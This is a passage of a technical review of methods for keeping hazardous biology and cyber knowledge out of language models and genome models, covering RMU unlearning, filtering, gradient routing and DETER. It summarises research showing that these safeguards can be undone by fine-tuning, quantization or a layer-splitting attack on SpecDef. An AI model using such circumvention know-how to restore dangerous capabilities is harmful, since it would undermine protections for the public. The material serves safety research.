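
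Training then reduces a weighted sum of the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

As a made-up example, suppose that activations have only two numbers, $u$ is (0.6, 0.8), and $c$ is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token starts at (1, 2), which gives a forget loss of 25 + 36 = 61. A harmless token starts at (2, 1), and its retain loss is zero because it hasn't moved yet. If a change to the weights moves the hazardous token to (5, 7) and the harmless one to (2.1, 1.2), the forget loss falls to 2 and the retain loss rises to 0.05. With $\alpha$ at 1,200, the value Li and colleagues used for one of their models, the total is 2 + 60 = 62, slightly worse than the original 61. If a different change moves the hazardous token just as far but the harmless one only to (2.01, 1.02), the total is 2.6. Training therefore favours changes that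 affect hazardous text and almost nothing else.

The direction is random because Li and colleagues found that the choice of direction hardly mattered. Their first version steered activations toward one meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. They dropped that direction after further tests showed that the forgetting came from making the activations much larger. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically why this disrupts the output. Steering the activations this way lowers the model's confidence in each next token, so it writes wrong answers or nonsense.

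RMU takes little compute. Li and colleagues changed the weights in only three layers and tried runs of 150 to 500 updates. Their hazardous text was the papers behind WMDP's biology questions, plus passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. For the ordinary text, they used WikiText. They had also collected general biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the ordinary text was quite unlike the hazardous text. They suggest that with more similar text, the model began to relearn what they were trying to remove.

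### What it removes, and what goes with it

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open chat models. The scores below are percentages, and guessing yields about 25.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cyber | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
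| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods. Three of them lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 7 to 17 points and still left its WMDP biology score at 44 percent or higher. RMU also did little damage to the models' conversation, as judged by GPT-4. Newer methods have improved slightly on RMU. The one in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reached lower WMDP scores on two models, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

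The overall MMLU score obscures the main drawback because it averages dozens of subjects, most of them unrelated to weapons. Two of the three models lost essentially all their measurable knowledge of ordinary virology, and all three lost a good deal of their knowledge of computer security, losses that a nurse or a network administrator would notice immediately.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, offer a way to see this spillover inside the model. Their method, TRIAGE, uses hazardous text, harmless text from the same field and general text. For each kind of text $C$ and each weight $\theta_i$, it estimates how sensitive the model's prediction error $\mathcal{L}$ is to that weight:

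$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

It then compares the whole list of sensitivities before unlearning, $F$, with the list afterwards, $F'$:

$$\Delta(C) = \frac{\lVert F(C) - F'(C)\rVert}{\lVert F(C)\rVert} \times 100\%$$

A precise method would produce a large shift on hazardous text and small shifts on harmless text from the same field and on general text. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU produced shifts of 7.05 percent on hazardous text, 6.04 percent on the neighbouring harmless text and 0.24 percent on general text. The difference between the first two figures is smaller than the margin of error on the second. By the usual measure, RMU also made the model about 10,000 times worse at predicting hazardous text and about 100 times worse at predicting harmless text from the same field. RMU can therefore separate biology and hacking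 text from encyclopedia text, but it is less able to separate dangerous biology from harmless biology. This may be partly because WikiText included no examples of the biology that the model should retain.

Of the 12 methods that Ataee and Triantafillou tested, several barely changed Llama, and a variant of RMU affected neighbouring text slightly more than its target. The results varied by model. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that the results also don't show whether the knowledge is gone, since sensitivity can change a lot while the knowledge remains in the weights.

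Unlearning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that nobody tried to remove. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced RMU's random direction with one representing a concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. The models still forgot the WMDP material. But after hazardous text was steered toward positive sentiment, Zephyr labelled 44.9 percent of negative film reviews as positive, up from 13.3 percent before unlearning and compared with 16.8 percent when the direction was random. Steering toward truthfulness raised Zephyr's score on one version of TruthfulQA from 39.0 to 44.9 percent. A developer could therefore shift a model's outlook, deliberately or by accident, while claiming only to remove virology. The proposal to separate knowledge from values depends on keeping the two edits apart, and anyone who downloads an unlearned model should check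 for such changes.

### Hidden or removed

Li and colleagues found some evidence that RMU removed knowledge. A linear probe, a very simple program trained to read the right answer from the unlearned model's activations, did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran a program that searches for character strings that make a model comply. It got hazardous answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or seven hours of computing. They ran this search on only two prompts.

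The WMDP scores suggest another explanation. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still scored about 40 percent on the biology questions, while the three models scored between 31 and 34 percent after RMU. A model that merely lacked the facts should still be able to use clues in the wording. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but RMU seems to stop the model from processing the question at all. The knowledge could then still be in the weights, even though the model can't use it.

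Fine-tuning the model on hazardous papers would raise its score whether the training uncovered old knowledge or supplied new knowledge, so the speed of the rise wouldn't show whether unlearning had removed the knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that distinguishes uncovered knowledge from new knowledge.

They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that a developer trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning removes the fact completely, nobody could tell from the weights which world the model came from. In the language of information theory, if $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the two must share no information:

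$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Nobody can directly measure whether a large model still holds knowledge after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and make the model unlearn all of them. Then they divide the facts into two groups, fine-tune the model on the first group and test it on the second. If the model recalls the second group, it can't have learned those facts from the first, so it must have kept them, and the fine-tuning merely undid whatever was blocking them.

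Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, which they fine-tuned on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. One set of facts consisted of historical dates. Another came from WMDP, after they removed questions that relied on the same information. A third came from MMLU, whose subjects they sorted into ten broad, largely unrelated categories. They tried RMU and two other unlearning methods, one that trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and one that trains it on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that the model lost at most 5 percent of its accuracy on the material it was meant to keep.

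Their measure is the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

Both accuracies were measured on facts left out of the fine-tuning. For everything the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU, and this restored most of the lost accuracy. Even when they made RMU strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained material to 25 percent, fine-tuning recovered most of the unlearned dates.

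If the facts were not independent, fine-tuning on the first group could have taught the model the second. Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and random birth years. When they fine-tuned a model that had not previously seen the birth years on some of them, it scored at most 31.2 percent on the others. They also built a model that hid some birth years while still reporting others, and fine-tuning quickly raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35 to 83 percent.

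Unlearning partly succeeded in only one case, when Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birth years by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, not far above what guessing would produce. The third, RMU, still hid the facts without removing them. Facts learned in a brief round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so a researcher who tests unlearning only on freshly taught facts could easily overestimate how well it works.

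A method that fails the test has not removed the knowledge, and RMU failed it clearly. But passing doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a method that hid each fact differently might also pass. The test also works only for separate facts. Much of the danger in cybersecurity lies in skill, and there is no obvious way to split a skill such as programming so that practising one half gives no help with the other.

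### Recovery without hazardous text

An attacker could obtain hazardous papers anyway, so recovering hidden knowledge from the model mostly saves them work. The problem is more serious for people customizing the model honestly, because hidden knowledge can return when nobody is trying to retrieve it.

Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn five MMLU categories, then fine-tuned it on four of them, and the fifth returned as well. The same unlearning had blocked all five, so reversing it for four also reversed it for the fifth. This suggests that a model made to unlearn both virology and hacking could regain one when someone retrains it on the other.

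A customizer could restore hazardous knowledge by accident. Suppose that a medical school downloads a model treated with RMU, finds that it has lost introductory virology, and fine-tunes it on a standard textbook that contains nothing dangerous. RMU blocked the textbook material and the hazardous material together, so unblocking one may unblock the other. Deeb and Roger didn't test this exact case, but Li and colleagues found that general biology text made RMU work less well, which also suggests that the two kinds of material are linked.

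Training on unrelated text can restore unlearned knowledge, just as it can defeat circuit breaking. Ataee and Triantafillou list earlier studies in which supposedly forgotten knowledge came back after training on benign data, after training on the text a method was meant to preserve, and in one case after a single step of fine-tuning. In another study, quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer digits) restored it. People routinely quantize open models to fit them on a laptop, and would not think of this as training or as tampering with a safeguard.

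These studies used different methods and models, so they don't show that every edit restores hazardous knowledge to every unlearned model. But the proposal works only if ordinary customization doesn't restore that knowledge, and a developer who has used RMU can't promise that it won't.

### Making relearning slow

A developer might try to make the remaining knowledge slow to recover. Li and colleagues had already found that RMU alone doesn't make recovery slow. In an appendix, they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the hacking texts until its error stopped falling, and its score on WMDP's cyber questions recovered. They concluded that RMU doesn't reduce the risk from open models.

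*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng et al., 2026) compares ten defences by counting the fine-tuning steps a model needs to pass 60 percent on WMDP biology. It repeats the attack with different learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. The table shows four of the models, each at the learning rate that worked best for the attacker.

| Model | Score before the attack | Steps to pass 60 percent |
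|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 48.2 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with RMU | 25.9 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with TAR | 29.0 | 66 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model | 40.8 | 126 |

None of the nine defences that developers apply after pretraining lasted more than 66 training steps. But at the lowest learning rate, the model with TAR scored only 30.7 percent after 510 steps, so testing that setting alone would have made the defence look very strong.

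The filtered model lasted longer than any of the unlearned ones, but its figure is surprisingly low, given that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps. The two results measure different things, however. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 52.8 percent on the full test before any attack, so a filtered model that passes 60 percent has gained more than filtering removed. Some of that gain may be skill at answering this kind of question.

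Rosati and colleagues then tried to build a better defence from the mathematics of training. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, and the largest safe step is roughly

$$\eta = \frac{1}{L}$$

where $L$ measures how sharply the loss can curve. If $L$ is enormous, a normal step overshoots and ruins the model, while a safe step is too small to change anything. Their method, SpecDef, creates this situation on purpose. It multiplies some of the strongest components of a few layers by a large number and adds extra layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay the same. With a multiplier of 10,000, Llama broke down within about a dozen steps of fine-tuning at every learning rate they tried. At the three multipliers for which they report MMLU scores, the score moved by no more than 0.6 points.

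SpecDef blocks fine-tuning on every subject. It might suit a developer who wants to stop users from accidentally removing safeguards. But it would also stop someone from fine-tuning the model to have different values, and that person would have little reason to prefer the model to a closed one. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions could slow training on chosen subjects only.

Determined attackers can also get around it. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows about the defence can restore normal training by making the model larger. If the largest multiplier in the weights is $M$, an attacker who replaces each layer with $k$ layers can reduce it to

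$$M^{1/k}$$

The attack's overhead grows only in proportion to $k$, while the multiplier shrinks very fast. When Rosati and colleagues protected one layer of Llama with a multiplier of a billion, three additional layers were enough for the attack, and the model passed 60 percent after 30 steps. Protecting every layer increases the overhead. For a model of 360 million parameters, the most demanding case they tried required about ten times as many parameters and lengthened each training step from 2.7 seconds to 7.5. That would deter a casual user, but they don't expect it to stop a state.

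Under fairly standard assumptions, the proof applies to any defence that works by slowing down training. It doesn't cover a model that never learned the subject, where the attacker also has to find the missing text.

### Moving to fresh weights

If a model's weights still contain the knowledge after unlearning, a developer could train a new model without those weights, as Lee and colleagues argue in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). The developer first makes a model unlearn the subject, then trains a fresh model to imitate its outputs, a process called distillation. Because the fresh model never receives the old weights, it has no obvious way to acquire knowledge that the first model still stores but no longer expresses, so an attacker would have to teach it the subject from the beginning.

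Training a fresh model gives up much of what made unlearning attractive, because the developer has to pay for a long training run to teach it everything except the hazardous knowledge from scratch. The extra cost would be smaller for a company that already distils its large models into cheaper ones, since it would do that training anyway.

A distilled model would probably also copy the first model's gaps. If RMU had left the first model guessing at introductory virology questions, the distilled model would learn to guess too. With ordinary RMU, a vaccine researcher could probably recover that knowledge with a little fine-tuning, because it is still in the weights. After distillation, the researcher would have to teach the model that knowledge again, just as the attacker would.

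## Token filtering, localisation and suppression during pretraining

Unlearning starts only after pretraining has put the knowledge into the weights, so several groups have instead tried to improve the pretraining filter that O'Brien and colleagues built. A better classifier would make fewer mistakes than their word list, but it would still have to keep or discard each document whole. If a long history of vaccination contains two sentences that a developer wants to leave out, the filter must either keep those sentences or discard the whole document.

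### A classifier for weapons text

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared six ways of scoring documents to keep information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model. The method that needed the least compute measured how densely terms from a list of hazardous names appeared in a document. A less common method compared two language models, one of which had trained on weapons text. If that model predicted a document much better than the ordinary model did, the document probably resembled weapons text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about what counts as harmful, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples performed best.

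The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had Claude write some. It wrote the harmful documents by answering WMDP questions and the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. They graded each method by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most of the harmful documents and flags few harmless ones. Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small model 0.94. They used the small model because running Sonnet over a whole training set would have cost too much.

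They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of examples in each. The unfiltered model scored 33.7 percent on WMDP and the filtered one 30.8 percent. With chance at 25 percent, the share of the above-chance score that survived was

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

so the filter removed about a third of the measurable knowledge. Prose, code, general MMLU questions and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions showed no significant loss. The mathematics results were too noisy to show a clear pattern.

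A one-third reduction is modest, and the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance. The experiment also gives a reason to distrust a classifier's test score. Sonnet had the best F1 score, but when Chen and colleagues added it as a second step after the small classifier, filtering slightly raised the pretrained model's performance on hazardous questions. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude wrote for the test. They left fine-tuning attacks for future work, so their result doesn't show how well filtering would withstand them in an open-weight model.

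### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens and leave the rest of the document in place. They had reason to think that models learn from fragments, because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, picked up some French from the short phrases those pages quoted.

Their largest model has 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show much on a test of dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. A small model can learn enough medicine for researchers to measure its loss, and public medical exams already exist. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which the model should retain. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages.

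Rathi and Radford tried two versions of the filter. In loss masking, the model reads the whole document, but training ignores how well it predicts the medical tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 if token $x_t$ is medical and 1 otherwise. The model still sees medical tokens as context for later tokens, so it may learn something about them indirectly. The second version, removal, also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, which prevents this indirect learning but leaves gaps in the text.

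Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word such as "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security. To get labelled examples, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. They ran one on Google's Gemma 2 9B, and Claude identified 600 medical features. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them, so that it would cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". Labelling the whole training set this way would have been far too slow, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that reads the text in both directions. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages.

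Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering on models of 521 million parameters, removing between 3 and 50 percent of the text. For the same loss of medical capability, token filtering caused a smaller loss in biology. With their largest models, both methods reduced scores on two medical licensing and entrance exams to about chance. The methods differed more on free-form answers to common health questions. The token-filtered models answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering reduced correct answers less. In one incorrect answer, a filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

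The researchers measured how the effect changes with model size by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model does. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal, it was about one 7,000th of the computation used to train the filtered model. With document filtering, it was about one 30th. Both gaps widened as the models got larger. The 7,000-fold figure seems to rest on some extrapolation, though. If computation grows with the square of model size, as it does when researchers scale training text in proportion to parameters, the smallest unfiltered model in the series used only about 900 times less computation than the largest. Despite the widening gap, larger filtered models still predict medical text better than smaller filtered ones, but by less than their extra training would normally give.

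Token removal also slowed relearning. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on PubMed, a library of biomedical papers, until each predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much text as a model treated with RMU, the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as much, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as much.

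A model with no medical knowledge could still learn to decline medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused about twice as many unseen health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions more often. The document-filtered model, by contrast, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token filtering makes the task easy because the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. This partly answers Kawin Ethayarajh's worry that a filtered model would be too naive to notice a dangerous request, but only for the subject as a whole, because the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer would have trouble training a model to follow different rules for different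 parts of a removed subject.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these filters depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their token labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, because a large enough model can still use the remaining text to learn the subjects it is meant to know. But the most aggressive filters made Rathi and Radford's models worse at everything.

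Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, take a different approach, which lets the model read the hazardous text but confines what it learns from that text to weights that the developer later deletes. The idea comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. During training, the software computes a gradient for each batch of text, which gives the direction and size of the change to every weight. Cloud and colleagues controlled which weights each batch could change. Shilov and colleagues' version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and handles text in three ways:

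- If the label marks a text as hazardous, the model reads it with all its weights, but only the reserved weights change.
- If the label marks a text as harmless, the software switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to do without them.
- If a text has no confident label, the model trains on it normally.

Writing $\theta_f$ for the reserved weights and $\theta_r$ for the rest, with learning rate $\eta$, a simplified update on hazardous text is

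$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_f}\mathcal{L}, \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r$$

After training, the developer sets $\theta_f$ to zero.

This can work even if the classifier misses some hazardous text. Once the reserved weights predict text about the subject well, training on unlabelled text about it mostly changes those same weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients in a trained model with all the controls turned off.

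Researchers tested the effect of missed text by removing Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage into the remaining weights was therefore equivalent to less than 1 percent of the unlabelled text, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

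In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. They used labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which sorts whole articles, so plenty of biology remained in articles on other subjects. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM left the model worst at biology. The SGTM and strictly filtered models both needed further training on 92 million tokens of biology text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 85 million for the weak filter and 13 million for RMU. By the paper's percentages, 92 million tokens is about two thirds of all the biology in the original training text.

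Shilov and colleagues measured only how well these models predicted text, because the models were too small for WMDP. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend the idea in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* with GRAM, a method that gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. They trained a model of 800 million parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Removing a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and the model resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one. When they stripped the labels from half the data, GRAM removed the subjects better than filtering did. The only advantage over filtering that persisted up to 5 billion parameters was lower cost, because a single training run can replace several filtered ones.

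A company could use GRAM to give virologists a model with the virology module and everyone else a model without it. An open-weight developer could publish only the version without the module. But most customization starts from an instruction-following assistant, and Roland and colleagues list how to turn a GRAM model into one as an open problem. Anthropic has not used GRAM in a production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

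### Training against the removed text

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of the documents that filtering removes. They train a model on the remaining text as usual, but interrupt training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting the removed documents.

Glarou and Jaggi follow Rathi and Radford in using medicine as the stand-in for hazardous knowledge and FineWeb-Edu as the training text. A classifier ranks the documents by how medical they are. Glarou and Jaggi remove the top documents until these add up to 20 percent of the tokens, a deliberately wide cut that catches 99 percent of medical documents along with many others. For the interruptions they use only the top 5 percent, where 94 percent of documents are medical, because any biology page in this set would train the model to be bad at biology.

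An ordinary training step takes a batch $x$ of filtered text and moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss $\ell$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta; x)$$

After every 50 of these, a suppression step takes a batch $y$ of removed medical text and moves the weights the opposite way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta; y)$$

The number $c$ makes the suppression step larger than an ordinary one. It was 5 for most of the models and 3 for the largest, which has 1.03 billion parameters. The largest model went through roughly 1,250 suppression steps, which added about 2 percent to the computation.

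During training, an optimizer adjusts each raw gradient using a running record of recent gradients. Glarou and Jaggi found that the two kinds of step need separate records. In a small test model, the loss on biology text was 25.60 higher than an unfiltered model's when the steps shared a record, and 0.57 higher when the records were separate. Sharing a record also appeared to suppress medicine far more, but nearly all of the extra suppression disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

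Raising the loss on unwanted text is one of the oldest unlearning methods and is known for damaging models. It increased the text needed for relearning by only about 5 percent when applied to a filtered model of 521 million parameters after pretraining, but 13.5-fold when spread through pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the ordinary training steps keep rebuilding useful predictions while the suppression steps work against medical ones. They also tried six gentler objectives, such as training the model to be maximally uncertain about medical text, but none gave a better balance between resistance to relearning and general ability.

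The table gives their results for the 1.03-billion-parameter models. The first column of figures shows how much PubMed text an attacker needs to make each model predict PubMed as well as the unfiltered model does. The other columns show how much higher each model's loss is than the unfiltered model's before any attack, on correct exam answers or on general web text.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed (millions) | Medical answers | Biology answers | General text |
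|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | +1.27 | +0.44 | −0.02 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.06 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.06 |
| DETER | 2.09 | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.01 |

DETER needed about 20 times as much text as document filtering, up from 3 times for a model of 113 million parameters. After RMU, the model appeared to know slightly less about medicine than after DETER, but this effect was much easier to reverse.

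Token filtering does worse in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments than Rathi and Radford's results suggest. Rathi and Radford found that reversing token filtering took almost nine times as much text as reversing document filtering, whereas Glarou and Jaggi found that it took just over twice as much. The models and optimizers differ, which may explain some of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter also removed an unusually broad set of documents, which makes it a stronger baseline.

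### How much resistance two million tokens buys

The 20-fold difference is large, but 2.09 million tokens is very little text. Assuming about 6,000 tokens per scientific paper, DETER fails after fine-tuning on some 350 papers, and document filtering alone fails after about 17. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the attack on DETER took about 51 steps and the attack on the filtered model took two or three. Because the filtered model failed in so few steps, a difference of one step there would move the ratio between roughly 17 and 25. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small, and every method they tested eventually failed.

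These counts are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, mainly because the two papers set different targets. Predicting PubMed text well is easier than knowing medicine, since much of it depends on style and vocabulary. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model reached the PubMed target after 0.12 million tokens, but its loss on medical exam answers had risen slightly.

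The exam questions are therefore the better measure of what an attacker recovers, and DETER's advantage on them is less clear. Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack on their largest model to about 16 million tokens. When the attack ended, DETER was still worse at medical questions than the filtered model, but it had lost its advantage over token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the two methods could work together, but they didn't test this.

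DETER could also leave some information about the documents it suppresses in the weights, because it trains on them in reverse, whereas filtering keeps them away from the model. Deeb and Roger's test, which restores some facts and checks whether others return, would help to check this. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their models only on PubMed, so their results don't show whether training on company manuals or a new set of political opinions would weaken the suppression. If it did, the model's resistance would presumably fall toward that of ordinary filtering, which is still better than RMU's.

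### The cost to neighbouring subjects

These methods, like RMU, usually preserve general ability and mostly harm knowledge closely related to the removed subject. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they made their filter too aggressive, with the largest losses in chemistry and biology.

Shilov and colleagues measured the pattern on Wikipedia. For each method and each kind of text, they estimated how much less training computation an ordinary model would need to predict the text equally well. A score of 38 percent means that an ordinary model would need 38 percent less computation.

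| Wikipedia text | Weak filter | SGTM | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, the subject to remove | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 38% | 67% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | 5% | −15% |

The filters have negative scores in the last row because the researchers replaced the removed articles with more text on other subjects. SGTM slightly reduces general ability and greatly reduces knowledge of medicine and chemistry. This reduction is much smaller than with strict filtering, which removes those subjects from the training data, but more than five times as large as with the weak filter. In return, SGTM removes slightly more biology knowledge than the weak filter, which already removed most of it. The tradeoff would look better if the classifier missed more biology text.

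In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, most of DETER's damage to biology performance came from the filter it builds on. In probabilities calculated from their loss figures, the filtered model with 1.03 billion parameters gave each token of a correct biology answer, on average, about 64 percent of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. Adding DETER lowered this to about 55 percent, while the figure was 36 percent with token filtering and 32 percent with RMU. DETER did more damage to smaller models. At 113 million parameters, it doubled the filter's damage, although the largest model's gentler setting accounts for some of the difference.

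Rathi and Radford found that token filtering spares more biology than document filtering when both damage medicine equally. Token filtering did poorly on biology in Glarou and Jaggi's test, but the two results are not directly comparable. Glarou and Jaggi set token filtering to hide 20 percent of all tokens, about twice the share that best matched their labels, and it damaged medicine much more than their document filter did. A developer can choose almost any point along the trade-off between removal and collateral damage, so a figure for collateral damage is hard to interpret without the matching figure for removal.

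Suppression also harms some parts of biology more than the averages show. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on biology preprints, with immunology, microbiology and six other fields close to medicine in a separate group. Suppression raised loss most in that group at every model size.

### One stand-in and small models

Medicine is a convenient stand-in for hazardous knowledge, but the two differ in ways that affect the result. Medicine is a huge subject with its own vocabulary, and it makes up at least 5 percent of FineWeb-Edu. The details of making a pathogen more dangerous are a small part of virology and share its vocabulary. A classifier will be less able to separate them from the rest of the field, and a larger share of the text it removes will be useful. Medical text is also free and plentiful, while good text on weapons is scarcer, which could make DETER's extra resistance more valuable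 than it seems.

None of these experiments settles what happens in the models that people want to customize. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, and their largest is about a thousandth the size of Kimi K2. Resistance grew with size across their models, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend for filtering could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses, or from a handful of examples that a search tool retrieves.

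## Genome and protein models trained without viral sequences

Filtering web text is difficult partly because nobody has sorted the web by subject. But biological databases list the organism that each DNA or protein sequence came from, so developers training a model on sequences can exclude viruses by name. Some developers have done this before releasing their models openly, and other researchers have since tried to restore the missing knowledge.

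### What the models learn from sequences

DNA is a chain of nucleotides, chemical units of four kinds that biologists write as A, C, G and T. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, each with its own letter. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute developed with Nvidia and several universities, is trained to predict the next nucleotide in a stretch of DNA, much as a language model is trained to predict the next word. ESM-2, a protein model, is trained to fill in hidden amino acids.

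Nobody tells these models what a sequence does. But evolution tends to weed out changes that damage an organism, so a sequence that a model finds improbable is often one that works badly. To judge a mutation, a researcher can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the mutated and original sequences:

$$s = \log p(\text{mutated}) - \log p(\text{original})$$

A strongly negative score suggests a harmful mutation. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), Evo 2 was over 90 percent accurate at separating harmless from potentially disease-causing mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer. It can also write new sequences as long as the genome of a simple bacterium.

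Viruses are the main concern because predictions that could help a vaccine developer prepare for a new variant could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes models that predict the properties of pathogens as few but particularly important for biosecurity.

Developers typically publish the weights of genome and protein models, which are small enough for a university laboratory to run and modify. These models also have no built-in refusals to remove. A genome model receives a string of letters instead of a request in words, so refusal training has no obvious equivalent. Safety therefore depends almost entirely on leaving viral sequences out of the training data.

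The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, which describes an open protein model, lists removing virus data from the training set as a safety measure. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria.

Excluding viral sequences appeared to work. Evo 2 predicted the viral genomes left out of its training data poorly, and its mutation scores did not correlate with laboratory measurements on proteins from human viruses. When the developers tried to make it generate such proteins, its output was effectively random. They also warned that further training for a specific task might get around the safeguard.

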